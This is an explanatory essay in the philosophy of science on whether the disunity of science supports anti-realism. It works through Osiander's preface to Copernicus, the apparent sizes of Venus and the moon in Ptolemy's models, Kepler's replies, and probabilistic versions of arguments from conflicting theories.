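# Does the disunity of science support anti-realism?

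## What is scientific realism, and what does it mean to call science disunified?

Scientific realism is the view that successful scientific theories are at least approximately true, including their claims about things nobody can observe, such as electrons. Anti-realism is any view that denies this, or withholds belief in it, for all or part of science. The dispute is about as old as modern science. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism*, Cardinal Bellarmine regarded Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy as a useful instrument that fitted the observations, while Galileo held that the planets really orbit the sun.

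Most of the modern debate concerns two arguments against realism, underdetermination and the pessimistic induction. A less familiar argument starts from the disunity of science, the claim that the sciences do not form one system of theories, methods or kinds of thing.

### Realism and the two standard arguments against it

The main argument for realism uses an everyday form of reasoning. Lyons (2025), in *Scientific Realism*, traces it to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who called it abduction. We observe something surprising, see that it would be unsurprising if a certain hypothesis were true, and conclude that we have reason to suspect the hypothesis is true. For example, someone who hears scratching in the wall at night and finds the cheese gone infers that there is a mouse. Realists apply the same reasoning to things too small to see, but they draw the stronger conclusion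 that we are justified in believing the hypothesis. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart argued in 1963 that cloud chambers, in which charged particles leave visible trails, behave just as we should expect if electrons exist, and that their behaviour would otherwise be a coincidence on a cosmic scale.

Smart wanted to explain the behaviour of instruments, and Hilary Putnam extended the argument to the success of science as a whole. Putnam argued that this success would be a miracle if scientific theories were not true, which is why the argument is called the "no-miracles argument". P. Kyle Stanford's *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* (2003) states it more formally as the claim that the approximate truth of current theories is the best, and perhaps the only, explanation of their empirical success.

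Underdetermination is the argument that the evidence fits several incompatible theories and so cannot tell us which is true. In steps:

1. For any theory we accept, there is a rival that contradicts it about unobservable things and yet agrees with it about everything observable.
2. Evidence can favour one theory over another only where the two disagree about something observable.
3. So the evidence gives us no reason to believe our theory rather than its rival.

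The French mathematician Henri Poincaré supplied a classic example. Suppose surveyors sight along light rays between three mountaintops and find that the angles of the triangle add up to 180 degrees. They could conclude that space is Euclidean, the flat space of school geometry. They could also hold that space is curved like a sphere, so that the true sum exceeds 180 degrees, and that some force bends the light just enough to hide the difference. The anti-realist needs only the point that the measurement fits both accounts and so does not establish which is true. Poincaré himself drew the stronger conclusion that there is no fact about the geometry of space and that physicists choose one by convention.

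Realists usually answer that we can judge theories by their simplicity and explanatory power as well as by the evidence, and that a force whose only effect is to disguise the shape of space counts against the theory that needs it. Realists then have to show that simpler theories are more likely to be true, and not just more convenient, which was Poincaré's reason for preferring the simpler geometry.

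The pessimistic induction draws on history. It is the argument that many successful past theories proved false, so present ones probably will too:

1. Many past theories were successful in their day, and scientists later rejected what those theories implied about the unobservable world.
2. Present theories are successful too, and we know of nothing that makes their success different in kind.
3. So present theories are probably false about the unobservable world as well.

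Augustin Fresnel's theory of light is a standard case. Fresnel took light to be a disturbance in the ether, an invisible medium filling space, and gave correct equations for how strongly a surface reflects it. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism then explained light in terms of fields, and physicists eventually gave up the ether. Larry Laudan made such cases central to the modern debate in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), which attacked the realist claim that later theories in a mature science preserve the apparent subject matter of earlier ones.

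Fresnel's theory also shows how realists reply. His equations survive in Maxwell's theory, and Poincaré argued in 1900 that the real knowledge lies in what survives in this way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes. Present-day realists generalise the point by believing only the parts of a theory that produced its success, and they expect later theories to keep those parts. These are easy to identify in a past theory, because we know what survived, but much harder to identify in a theory we still hold. In *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism*, Vickers (2013) presented new historical cases against this strategy and also considered a method for identifying at least some of the parts responsible for a theory's success in advance.

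Anti-realists disagree about what should replace realism. Instrumentalists hold that theories are tools for prediction and control and need not be true. The physicist Ernst Mach went further, treating science as an economical device for organising experience, with no literal significance. On a view like Mach's, asking whether a sentence about electrons describes them correctly is a mistake, like asking whether a slide rule is true.

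Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, the most influential anti-realist view of recent decades, concedes more to realism. Van Fraassen reads a claim about electrons literally. It is true if there are electrons of the kind described and false if there are none, and it may well be true. But he holds that science aims at empirical adequacy rather than truth about the unobservable. A theory is empirically adequate if all its claims about observable things are true. A physicist who accepts the theory of electrons therefore has to believe that it is right about trails in cloud chambers, including those nobody has looked at yet, but may stay agnostic about electrons. Musgrave, in *The 'Miracle Argument' For Scientific Realism*, therefore classes constructive empiricism among the views that grant that science may be true but deny that it seeks truth.

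Van Fraassen also replied to Smart that if every regularity we observe needs a deeper explanation, then so does every regularity at the deeper level, and the demand for explanation never ends. A realist who stops at some level has accepted an unexplained regularity, and van Fraassen saw no reason not to stop at the observable ones.

### What the unity of science meant

Galison, in *Meanings of scientific unity*, traces the rise of appeals to the unity of science to Germany around 1848, when a group of liberal physiologists wanted both a unified nation and a physiology based on Newtonian physics. One of them, Emil Du Bois-Reymond, declared in 1872 that all knowledge should rest on the mechanics of atoms. By 1900 the physicist Wilhelm Wien wanted to derive mechanics itself from electricity and magnetism.

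Between the world wars, the cause of unified science passed to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted to rebuild knowledge on logic and observation. Their version of unity was more modest than their reputation suggests. Rudolf Carnap argued that every science could express its claims in one language of everyday physical terms, but he left open whether biological laws follow from physical ones. Otto Neurath, the group's leading organiser, compared unified science to an orchestra, in which different instruments play together.

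Oppenheim and Putnam (1958) later made the stronger claim in *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis*. They arranged the objects of science on six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. Each thing above the lowest level has parts on the level below. A science of wholes undergoes "micro-reduction" when a theory of the parts can explain every observation that the theory of the wholes explained, and is at least as well organised. These reductions can be done in steps, so nobody would have to derive human behaviour directly from particle physics. Psychology might reduce to the behaviour of nerve cells, that behaviour to the cells' chemistry, and the chemistry to atomic physics. Oppenheim and Putnam admitted that no such unified science existed, but proposed as an empirical hypothesis that it could be attained.

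Unity can mean reduction to physics. It can also mean unity of method, the thesis that all empirical sciences share the same standards of evidence and explanation. A third thesis, held by some philosophers, is that there is a single correct classification of things into natural kinds. Gold is a natural kind on this view because samples of gold share many properties that occur together and that chemists can discover, but "gold or tiger" is not. A person could accept any of these theses while rejecting the others, and the critics of unity did not all reject the same one.

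### Fodor, Suppes and the Stanford School

The best-known attack on reduction is Jerry Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974), whose subtitle changed Oppenheim and Putnam's to "the disunity of science as a working hypothesis". Fodor agreed that everything is physical, and that each event economists or psychologists study is also a physical event that falls under the laws of physics. He called this token physicalism, a token being a single particular event, and argued that reduction requires much more.

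A law in a special science (any science other than basic physics) can have the form S₁ → S₂, meaning that situations of kind S₁ bring about situations of kind S₂. To reduce such a law to physics, a scientist needs a physical law P₁ → P₂ and two "bridge laws", S₁ ↔ P₁ and S₂ ↔ P₂, which match each kind in the special science with a kind in physics.

Fodor's example was Gresham's law, which economists usually put as "bad money drives out good". The law is about monetary exchanges, so reducing it to physics requires a physical kind that covers all of them and nothing else. But people have paid with strings of wampum, with dollar bills and by signing cheques. A physical description of every monetary exchange would be an enormous list of alternatives, of the form S ↔ P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₙ, and no law of physics concerns such a mixed collection. Fodor wrote that it would be "an accident on a cosmic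 scale" if monetary exchanges matched a genuine physical kind. Reduction is even harder because a bridge law would have to cover every possible form of money as well as the actual ones.

The same picture explains why the laws of economics have exceptions even if the laws of physics have none. Some physical forms of S₁ may have no lawful connection to any physical form of S₂, even though other forms of S₁ do.

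Philosophers still dispute how much this proves. In *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, Sober (1999) argued that the existence of many physical forms does not show that reduction fails, and that there is no objective reason to prefer the large-scale explanation to the small-scale one. For the question of realism, though, Fodor's assumption that there are special sciences "because of the way the world is put together" matters more. On this account, economists find real patterns that the vocabulary of physics does not pick out. Disunity of this kind does not threaten the truth of economics or physics.

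In an address to the Philosophy of Science Association's 1978 meeting, *The Plurality of Science*, Patrick Suppes (1981) argued that the sciences were not converging in language, subject matter or method. His daughter, who was taking a doctorate in neurophysiology, had given him a subscription to a supposedly expository journal, and after several attempts he decided that only people in neighbouring disciplines could read it. He added that specialists in one branch of physics could not follow the experimental handbooks of another. On subject matter, he pointed out that a computer with vacuum tubes and one with semiconductors can run the same program, so a description of the hardware misses what they have in common. He also thought we would never be able to compute the results of quantum chemistry from the basic laws of quantum mechanics, because there are too many combinations to work through,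 as there are in chess.

These points are not equally strong. Outsiders' inability to follow a field's journals reflects only what the outsiders know. The limits of computation restrict what chemists can derive, but the laws of quantum mechanics may still be true of every molecule. The computer example is stronger, but it resembles Fodor's point about money, which he did not see as a problem for realists.

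Suppes nevertheless ended up close to anti-realism. He rejected the view that science gets ever closer to a fixed set of truths and preferred an "instrumental conception", in which scientists solve one set of problems after another with theories built for the purpose. Each theory may improve on the last without the series approaching anything, just as the whole numbers increase without approaching a limit. Suppes kept some notion of truth but was sceptical of any global version of it.

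According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021), his programme grew into the Stanford School, whose members included Nancy Cartwright, John Dupré, Peter Galison and Ian Hacking. Cartwright and Dupré went further and argued that our descriptions of the world are disunified because the world itself is disordered.

### Plurality and pluralism

Hardly anyone disputes that present-day scientists use many theories, models and classifications, but people disagree about whether this should last. According to Brandon's (2007) review of *Scientific Pluralism*, a 2006 collection, its editors Stephen Kellert, Helen Longino and Kenneth Waters distinguished plurality in the sciences from pluralism about science. Scientific pluralism is the view that several theories, models or classifications of the same subject can be legitimate and need not give way to a single one.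 Its opponents, the monists, hold that science aims at a single, complete and comprehensive account of the natural world.

A monist can accept temporary plurality. Planetary scientists, for example, have explained the origin of the moon by a giant impact, by capture, and by formation alongside the earth. Considering several hypotheses is sensible while the evidence is incomplete, and everyone involved can expect all but one to fail.

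Other cases are harder to classify. Brandon discusses Carla Fehr's essay in the collection on why sexual reproduction exists. One explanation is that mixing genes helps organisms keep ahead of their parasites. Another is that the cell division behind sexual reproduction allows organisms to repair damaged DNA. Fehr argued that such explanations belong to different frameworks, that each leaves out what is crucial to the other, and that biologists should therefore treat them pluralistically. Brandon replied that an explanation that leaves something out has merely ignored it, and that a fuller account could include both. They agree about what biologists do today but disagree about whether the explanations can be combined, and counting theories cannot settle that disagreement.

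What someone is a pluralist about also matters. Pluralists about kinds deny that there is one correct way to sort things. Biologists may group organisms by ancestry, interbreeding or ecological role, depending on what they are studying, and the groupings do not always coincide. Pluralists about method deny that there is one right way to investigate. Hasok Chang urges scientists to cultivate several systems of practice in the same field, partly for what each can achieve alone and partly for what they can achieve by interacting. Neither view implies that scientific claims conflict. An animal can belong to one group by descent and to another by its place in a food web, and two laboratories can study the same subject in entirely different ways and both be right.

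Pluralism about theories and models bears more directly on realism. Often the models are complementary, like a road map and a geological map of the same county. But physicists use several models of the atomic nucleus, and in some fields the models of a single phenomenon make conflicting assumptions about what it is and what causes its behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on pluralism treats these inconsistent models as a direct challenge to realism, because incompatible descriptions of one thing cannot all be true.

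If the disunity of science is an argument against realism, it seems different from the two standard ones, underdetermination and the pessimistic induction. The rival theories in an underdetermination argument agree about everything observable, and scientists may never have used or even formulated most of them. The pessimistic induction relies on theories that scientists have given up. An argument from disunity would instead rely on theories and models that scientists now accept and use side by side, each of which may succeed where the others fail. In a 2008 blog post, the philosopher of science Greg Frost-Arnold considered whether disunity gives us a reason against realism that the two standard arguments do not.

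## How did Osiander argue that a successful astronomy was not true?

In *From the disunity of science to anti-realism* (2008), Frost-Arnold admitted that he had no satisfactory formulation of the argument, only an analogy. He took the analogy from the unsigned preface to *On the Revolutions of the Heavenly Spheres* (1543), the book in which Nicolaus Copernicus argued that the earth moves round the sun. Andreas Osiander, a Lutheran theologian who oversaw the book's printing in Nuremberg, wrote the preface. He told readers that astronomical hypotheses need not be true. One of his reasons was that the standard theory of Venus gave the planet's position correctly but its size wrongly.

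### How an epicycle works

A planet usually drifts eastward against the stars, but occasionally it stops, moves westward for some weeks and then turns east again. Claudius Ptolemy, whose *Almagest* of the second century AD was the leading work of astronomy until Copernicus, reproduced this motion with two circles. The planet travels round a small circle, the epicycle, while the centre of the epicycle travels round a large circle, the deferent, which encloses the earth. On the outer part of the epicycle, the two motions carry the planet in the same direction. On the inner part, they oppose each other, and the planet appears to go backwards. A planet is therefore closest to us in the middle of its backward motion.

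The centre of Venus's epicycle always lies in roughly the same direction as the sun, so Venus swings from one side of the sun to the other and never goes far from it. The width of the swing gives the size of the epicycle. Ptolemy gave every deferent a radius of 60 units and scaled the epicycles to match, as Goddu explains in *Ptolemy, Copernicus, and Kepler on linear distances*. When Venus is at its greatest angle from the sun, about 46 degrees, our line of sight just touches the epicycle, so the epicycle's radius is 60 × sin 46°, or about 43⅙ units. Ptolemy wrote this as 43;10, meaning 43 and ten sixtieths.

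The calculation doesn't give the length of a unit in miles, because Venus would appear in the same directions at the same times if both circles were twice as big. But the ratio of the two radii determines how many times farther away Venus is at its farthest point than at its nearest, and an object twice as far away looks half as wide.

Jones describes the refinements Ptolemy added in *Limits of observation and pseudoempirical arguments in Ptolemy's Harmonics and Almagest*. The centre of the deferent lies slightly to one side of the earth, and the centre of the epicycle moves at a steady angular speed only as seen from a third point, the equant. These refinements change the distances for Venus only a little.

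### The two arguments in the preface

An astronomer, Osiander wrote in the preface to Copernicus's *On the Revolutions*, records the motions of the heavens and then devises hypotheses from which to calculate them. Since astronomers cannot discover the true causes, these hypotheses "need not be true nor even probable", and it is enough if the calculations agree with the observations. He then turned to Venus:

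1. Suppose that Venus really travels on its epicycle.
2. Then at its nearest it should look more than four times as wide as at its farthest, and its disc should cover more than sixteen times the area.
3. Nobody in any age has seen such a change.
4. So Venus does not really travel on the epicycle, although the epicycle gives its positions.

Osiander's figures were cautious. On Ptolemy's values, the greatest distance is the radius of the deferent plus that of the epicycle, and the least distance is the one minus the other:

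(60 + 43⅙) ÷ (60 − 43⅙) = 103⅙ ÷ 16⅚ ≈ 6.1

Venus should therefore look about six times as wide at its nearest as at its farthest, and its disc should be about 38 times as large in area. The deferent is also off-centre, which adds 1¼ units to the greatest distance and subtracts the same from the least. Including this raises the ratios to about 6.7 and 45.

Osiander's argument is a problem for anyone who infers truth from success. Gardner's *Realism and Instrumentalism in Pre-Newtonian Astronomy* quotes a thirteenth-century forerunner of the no-miracles argument, by the scholastic Bernardus de Virduno. He argued that Ptolemy's predictions had proved exact up to his own day, and that this could not have happened if the theory were false, because a small error at the beginning becomes a large one by the end. Osiander would reply that the theory had always contained a large error, in what it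 implied about the planets' apparent sizes.

Copernicus reasoned in much the same way in his letter to Pope Paul III, which follows the preface. If the older astronomers' hypotheses were not false, he wrote, observation would confirm everything that follows from them. He also complained that their work did not fit together, and compared them to an artist who takes hands, feet and a head from different models, each well drawn, and so produces "a monster rather than a man". But he concluded that astronomers needed a better theory, not that they should stop expecting a true one, as Osiander did.

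Osiander's other argument is an early case of underdetermination. He observed that astronomers sometimes have different hypotheses for the same motion, such as the sun's, which appears faster at some times of year than at others. The sun could be travelling at a steady speed round an eccentric circle, whose centre is some way from the earth, or on a small epicycle whose centre circles the earth. Osiander said that astronomers will choose the hypothesis that is easiest to grasp and that philosophers may look for something closer to the truth, but that neither will know anything for certain unless God reveals it.

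The Greek astronomer Hipparchus had already proved that the two hypotheses agree, and he found the agreement remarkable, according to Duhem in *To Save the Phenomena*. On the eccentric hypothesis, we get from the earth to the sun by taking a short step in a fixed direction, to the centre of the circle, and then a long step in a direction that turns once a year. On the epicycle hypothesis, we take the long step first. The short step still has a fixed direction, because the sun goes round the epicycle once a year in the opposite sense. The order of the steps doesn't affect where we end up, so the hypotheses agree. As Jones points out, they put the sun at exactly the same point in space at every moment, so they agree about its distance and size as well as its direction.

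The hypotheses disagree only about what carries the sun along its path, so no future observation of the sun could decide between them. But the example is less of a problem for realism than it looks, because a realist could believe in the path without taking a view on what carries the sun along it.

Jones describes a third model that better supports the sceptic. In it, the sun goes round the epicycle in the same direction as the epicycle goes round the earth. When fitted to the same solstices and equinoxes, this model gives the sun's direction to within a tenth of a degree of the others, a smaller difference than Ptolemy could measure. Yet it puts the sun nearest to us at the time of year when the others put it farthest away. The sun's apparent size could in principle have decided between them, since on either account the sun should look about a twelfth wider at its nearest than at its farthest.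 Ptolemy reported that he found no significant change. Still, the case shows why an astronomer who cares only about positions might want to look at sizes, which can distinguish theories that agree about positions.

The argument from the size of Venus, if it works, shows that the epicycle theory is false, whereas the argument about the sun shows only that we do not know which of two equally well-fitting hypotheses is true, though one of them may be. Gardner found the same division among astronomers of the period. Those who thought a theory conflicted with physics, Scripture or observation tended to deny that it was true, while those who thought its quantities undetermined or its subject beyond human knowledge only doubted it.

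### Did astronomers believe in their circles?

Ptolemy's own writings give mixed evidence about whether he thought his models were true. In his later *Planetary Hypotheses*, he said he could not account for all the motions at once but would show that "each by itself is well explained by its proper hypothesis". Gardner takes this to suggest that Ptolemy did not regard his models as a consistent whole, and so could not have believed that all of them described physical reality. Ptolemy also chose the eccentric circle over the epicycle for the sun because it was simpler, and showed no sign of worrying that the epicycle might be the true one.

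On the other hand, Ptolemy took some of the distances in his models literally. He calculated from his theory of the moon that its distance varies from about 33 to 64 times the radius of the earth, and he used these results to work out that the sun is 1,210 earth radii away. In the *Planetary Hypotheses* he nested the planets' spheres with no gaps between them. Mercury's sphere begins where the moon's ends, at 64 earth radii. Mercury's greatest distance is to its least as 88 is to 34, so its sphere extends to about 166, where Venus's begins. Venus's ratio is between six and seven, so its sphere extends to about 1,100, just short of the sun's least distance of 1,160. Ptolemy was therefore relying on the same change in distance that Osiander later used to argue that nobody should believe in the epicycle. Gardner concludes that Ptolemy was ambivalent, or at least that the evidence about his attitude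 is mixed.

Later critics objected to epicycles on physical grounds. Aristotle had taught that every simple motion is around, towards or away from the centre of the universe, but a planet on an epicycle circles some other point. The fifth-century philosopher Proclus therefore thought it ridiculous to take the theory literally. He added that people who live at the bottom of the universe must be content with approximations about the top of it, and that several systems of circles give the same results. But he also complained that if the circles are only inventions, astronomers are explaining the movements of real bodies by things that do not exist.

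Averroes, the twelfth-century Islamic philosopher, said more bluntly that epicycles and eccentric circles are impossible, and that the astronomy of his time "fits calculation but does not agree with what is". He wanted a new astronomy built on the principles of physics. So someone can regard the best available theory as a mere instrument and still think astronomers should look for a true one.

These objections depended on Aristotle's physics, which was wrong. The only physics the Venus argument needed was the rule that things look bigger when they are nearer.

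Historians disagree about how far this amounts to anti-realism. Gardner followed a long tradition in holding that most astronomers between Ptolemy and Copernicus aimed to calculate the angles at which planets appear, not to describe their true orbits. Barker and Goldstein (1998), in an abstract listed on PhilArchive, question the claim, common since Duhem, that sixteenth-century astronomy was instrumentalist, and contest the description of Osiander as an anti-realist. But they agree that Osiander placed the true physical nature of the heavens beyond human knowledge, as Frost-Arnold noted in an earlier post, *Osiander and anti-realism* (2005).

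People disagree about whether Osiander was an anti-realist partly because they use the word differently. He must have taken the claim about Venus's epicycle literally, because he argued that it was false. In this he differed from Mach, who later thought that theories have no literal significance. Osiander also thought that there was a truth about the heavens and that God could reveal it. But he withheld belief from the whole of astronomy, which is enough to make him an anti-realist about that science.

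### Kepler's reply to the sceptics

Johannes Kepler hated the preface. In 1609 he publicly identified Osiander as its author and insisted that Copernicus had believed his own hypotheses. He had already written a longer reply to similar views in about 1600, when he defended his employer, the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, against a rival who called himself Ursus and held that astronomical hypotheses are fictions.

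Kepler answered the complaint that nobody can see the causes of the planets' motions by comparing astronomers to doctors. Doctors can't see the inward cause of a disease but infer it from outward symptoms, he argued, and astronomers infer the form of a planet's motion from its visible positions in the same way.

Kepler answered the problem of underdetermination by arguing that hypotheses with exactly the same consequences are much rarer than the sceptics suppose. A false hypothesis can give a true result when a second error happens to cancel the first. In Kepler's example, Copernicus put both the moon and a certain star too low in latitude by the same amount, so he correctly predicted that the moon would pass in front of the star. But the two errors will not cancel when an astronomer combines the same hypothesis about the moon with other assumptions to predict something else. Kepler compared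 false hypotheses to liars, who need to remember what they have said, and held that they "betray themselves" when used on enough different matters.

In 1589 the Italian astronomer Giovanni Magini tried to build a Ptolemaic theory that would agree with tables based on Copernicus. According to Kepler, Magini's theory could not reproduce Copernicus's prediction that Mars sometimes has a larger parallax than the sun, meaning that Mars shifts more against the background when observers view it from different places.

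Ursus had also argued from the falsity of all earlier astronomical theories, an early form of the pessimistic induction. Kepler replied that astronomers had kept much from those theories, such as Ptolemy's finding that the stars are farthest away and the moon nearest.

Kepler's test works well against Ptolemy but much less well against Tycho, who kept the earth still, with the sun orbiting it and the other planets orbiting the sun. Tycho's system gives the sun and planets the same relative motions as Copernicus's. Gardner points out that, of Kepler's arguments, only those about the physical causes of motion favour Copernicus over Tycho. Kepler could reasonably reply that physics may also show an astronomical hypothesis to be false, but then astronomers have to accept physical arguments as evidence.

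Kepler and Osiander agree on the logic of the Venus case. Osiander took a hypothesis that correctly predicted the planet's positions, applied it to its apparent size and found that it failed, which is the procedure Kepler recommended. But Osiander thought we could never be justified in believing a hypothesis in astronomy, whereas Kepler thought we could if it survived many such tests.

### Frost-Arnold's imagined pluralist

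Frost-Arnold asked how a sixteenth-century believer in the disunity of science might have answered Osiander. This person would say that different theories explain different phenomena, and that Ptolemy's theory was meant to account for where the planets appear in the sky, not for how large or bright they look. On this view, only a believer in unified science would count the planets' apparent sizes against the theory, because doing so demands that one theory explain everything.

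Frost-Arnold objected that this lets a bad theory "off the hook". The pluralist discounts our evidence that the theory is false because that evidence lies outside the theory's target domain, the range of phenomena it is meant to explain. Osiander's own reasons concerned only astronomy, and in his 2005 post Frost-Arnold called them a "retail" argument for anti-realism, as opposed to a "wholesale" argument about science in general. He borrowed this distinction from the philosophers P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender. By 2008 he was wondering whether Osiander's idea might apply far more widely, if present-day science really is disunified.

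A reader of the 2008 post objected that every theory is incomplete. The standard model of particle physics could not account for mass without the Higgs boson, which nobody had yet found, and physicists rightly kept the model. Frost-Arnold agreed that failing to explain something is no reason to reject a theory, since we would then have to reject every theory. He was worried about people who use pluralism to excuse bad predictions. A theory of planetary positions would be merely incomplete if it implied nothing about size, but Ptolemy's theory, taken literally, implies that Venus changes sixfold in width.

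He added that the argument does not depend on a realist view of what science is for. How wide Venus looks is observable, so if the theory gets it wrong, it is not even empirically adequate, and van Fraassen would have no more reason to accept it than a realist would. The only option left is the instrumentalist's, which is to use the theory to calculate positions and believe nothing else it implies.

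The imagined pluralist's account of Ptolemy's aims is doubtful. Ptolemy's remark about proper hypotheses doesn't support ignoring sizes, because it concerns separate treatments of separate motions. He also estimated how wide the planets look, and Jones cites a passage of the *Almagest* in which Ptolemy expects a model to fit "pretty well all the phenomena". The pluralist would do better to quote Osiander, who warned readers not to accept as true "ideas conceived for another purpose", but Osiander treated that other purpose as a reason for not believing the theory.

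### Venus and the moon

The Venus example has a more serious problem, because Copernicus's system implies nearly the same change in apparent size. Kepler's teacher Michael Mästlin used a Copernican figure of 7,193 for the radius of Venus's orbit, taking the radius of the earth's orbit as 10,000. Venus is farthest from us on the other side of the sun, at 17,193, and nearest when it lies between us and the sun, at 2,807. The ratio is again about 6.1. The two systems must agree on this because Ptolemy and Copernicus worked from the same greatest angle between Venus and the sun, and that angle fixes the ratio of the two circles whichever body is at the centre.

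So if the sizes refuted Ptolemy, they also refuted Copernicus. The nineteenth-century historian William Whewell wrote in *Sequel to Copernicus* that the objection was a problem for both systems. He reports that Giordano Bruno tried to answer it by saying that luminous bodies do not obey the same laws of perspective as opaque ones.

In fact the change in size is real. Through a telescope, Venus grows from about 10 arcseconds across to about 66 (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). But to the naked eye it is little more than a point of light, so people judge its size by its brightness, and its phases hide most of the change. Venus shines by reflected sunlight. When it is on the far side of the sun, its lit face is turned towards us and we see a small full disc. As it comes nearer, more of the lit side faces away, until we see only a thin crescent. A disc six times as wide has 36 times the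 area, but if only one thirty-sixth of it is lit, the bright part is no larger than the small full disc was.

Galileo saw the phases of Venus in 1610 and published them in 1613. The University of Oxford's *Galileo's most decisive telescopic observation* describes how the planet looks smaller as the crescent fills out and larger as it wanes. These observations refuted Ptolemy's theory of Venus because of the phases, not the sizes. Museo Galileo's *Phases of Venus* explains that Ptolemy had placed Venus's epicycle between the earth and the sun, where the planet could only ever appear to us as a slender crescent. Tycho's system fit the observed phases as well as Copernicus's did.

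So Osiander's third premise was wrong, and so was Frost-Arnold's statement that Venus's apparent size does not vary as the theory requires. An astronomer of 1543 who ignored the apparent sizes of Venus would have been ignoring misleading evidence. This weakens the analogy, since we can no longer say that the pluralist was protecting Ptolemy from a genuine refutation, but it does not improve the pluralist's reasoning. The error was the assumption that a planet's brightness shows how wide it is, which the pluralist never questioned. The pluralist would have made the same excuse if the observations had been sound. Bruno's answer was mistaken, but he at least tried to explain why a true theory might seem to conflict with what we see.

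The moon is a better example, because the observations were sound. Ptolemy found that the moon strays up to about 5 degrees from its average position at new and full moon, and more than 7 degrees at half moon. To reproduce this, he brought the moon's epicycle closer to the earth at half moon, so that the same circle would produce a larger deviation. This improved the predicted positions, but it also brought the moon much closer. Its distance in the model ranges from 33 to 64 earth radii, so a half moon at its nearest should look about 1.9 times (64 ÷ 33) as wide as a full moon at its farthest.

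The moon's apparent width actually varies by only about a seventh. Anyone can see without a telescope that the half moon is not twice as wide as the full moon, since the straight edge of a half moon shows its full width. Goddu notes that Copernicus avoided the doubling by using a different arrangement of epicycles for the moon, which would have worked equally well with the earth at rest.

Here the imagined pluralist really would be excusing a false theory, and would have to say that Ptolemy's theory of the moon was never meant to give its distance. But Ptolemy used the theory to calculate that distance, which he then used to help find the distance of the sun. His predecessors would also have considered such questions part of astronomy. Duhem quotes a passage in which the Greek writer Geminus sharply distinguishes the astronomer's work from the physicist's, and assigns the sizes and relative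 distances of the earth, sun and moon to the astronomer.

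## How is disunity supposed to support anti-realism?

Frost-Arnold offered an analogy with Osiander's preface rather than an argument with premises. An anti-realist could base an argument on any of three claims about present-day science: that some successful theories imply falsehoods outside their target domains, that some accepted theories contradict each other, or that scientists are content to leave such contradictions unresolved. These claims lead to different conclusions, some much less anti-realist than others.

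### False consequences outside the target domain

1. Theory T is successful in its target domain.
2. Taken literally, T also has consequences outside that domain, and some of them are false.
3. So T is false, although it is successful.
4. Many of our present successful theories are like T.
5. So a theory's success in its target domain is no sign that the theory is true.

Ptolemy's theory of the moon fits the first three steps, since it predicted the moon's position well but implied changes in its apparent width that nobody sees. The fourth is the weakest premise, because its defender has to find present-day theories that imply something false and are not merely incomplete.

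The conclusion is also stronger than the premises allow. *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (Magnus and Callender 2004) illustrates this with a medical example. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. If 1,000 people take the test, about 51 will test positive and only one of them will be ill. Most positive results are therefore false, yet a positive result raises the chance of illness from one in 1,000 to about one in 51. In the same way, most successful theories could be false even though success is evidence of truth. A long list of successful but false theories therefore shows at most that success alone does not justify belief.

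Lyons avoids this difficulty by using such theories as counterexamples. He takes realists to be defending the general hypothesis that successful theories are approximately true, which a few counterexamples refute just as a few black swans refute the claim that all swans are white. If realists claim instead that most successful theories are approximately true, he replies, they concede that some successes are the "miracles" they promised to explain. Lyons took his counterexamples from history, but present-day theories would serve as well if they were not even approximately true. One false consequence in a distant domain seldom shows that, because a theory may be badly wrong about that domain and still nearly right about its main subject.

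If a single theory has a known false consequence, the argument supports disbelieving the theory, which is more than an agnostic such as van Fraassen wants. But as Frost-Arnold pointed out, a theory with a false consequence about something observable, in any domain, is not empirically adequate either, so van Fraassen could not accept it.

The general conclusion is also a problem for van Fraassen. A constructive empiricist who accepts a theory infers from its success so far that it is right about observations nobody has made yet. If success in one domain is no guide to what lies outside it, that inference is as doubtful as the realist's. The constructive empiricist could claim only that the theory is adequate within its domain, but a realist could likewise limit the claim of truth to that domain. The argument therefore favours instrumentalism and gives us no reason to prefer constructive empiricism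 to realism.

Sometimes the false consequence concerns something unobservable. In that case we think it false only because it contradicts another theory that we also accept.

### Conflict between accepted theories

1. T₁ and T₂ are both successful, and scientists accept both.
2. T₁ and T₂ contradict each other.
3. So at least one of them is false.
4. The evidence does not tell us which.
5. So we are not justified in believing either.

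The usual example is general relativity and quantum theory, which disagree about whether matter and energy affect the geometry of space and time.

Probability theory limits how strongly anyone can believe theories that exclude each other. If at most one of T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ can be true, then

P(T₁) + P(T₂) + … + P(Tₙ) ≤ 1

So if the n theories are equally credible, each has a probability of at most 1/n, and possibly much less, because all of them may be false. With two such theories, for example, neither can be more likely true than false.

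The limit of 1/n applies only if the theories are equally credible, so the fourth step is the weakest premise. Someone with better evidence for T₁ than for T₂ could consistently give them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

The limit also doesn't apply to what the theories have in common. If T₁ consists of the claims A and B, and T₂ consists of A and not-B, each theory may have a probability of 0.5 while A is certain. The argument therefore supports agnosticism only about the points on which the theories disagree. Magnus and Callender cite a case from the philosopher Alberto Cordero, who considered several versions of quantum theory that we may be unable to tell apart by experiment. He argued that we can still learn a great deal about what exists from what these versions share.

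Realists also have a more general way out, because they claim only that successful theories are approximately true. Suppose T₁ puts the length of a rod at exactly 100 centimetres and T₂ puts it at exactly 100.4. They cannot both be true, but if the rod is 100.2 centimetres long, each is right to within about a fifth of a per cent. Let A₁ be the claim that T₁ is approximately true, and A₂ the same claim about T₂. Since A₁ and A₂ can be true together, the limit becomes

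P(A₁) + P(A₂) ≤ 1 + P(A₁ and A₂)

A realist may now give each theory a probability of 0.95 of being approximately true, as long as they give a probability of at least 0.9 to both being approximately true. The two lengths could easily both be nearly right, but it is harder to see how two descriptions could be when they conflict over what sort of thing they describe, as some models of the atomic nucleus do.

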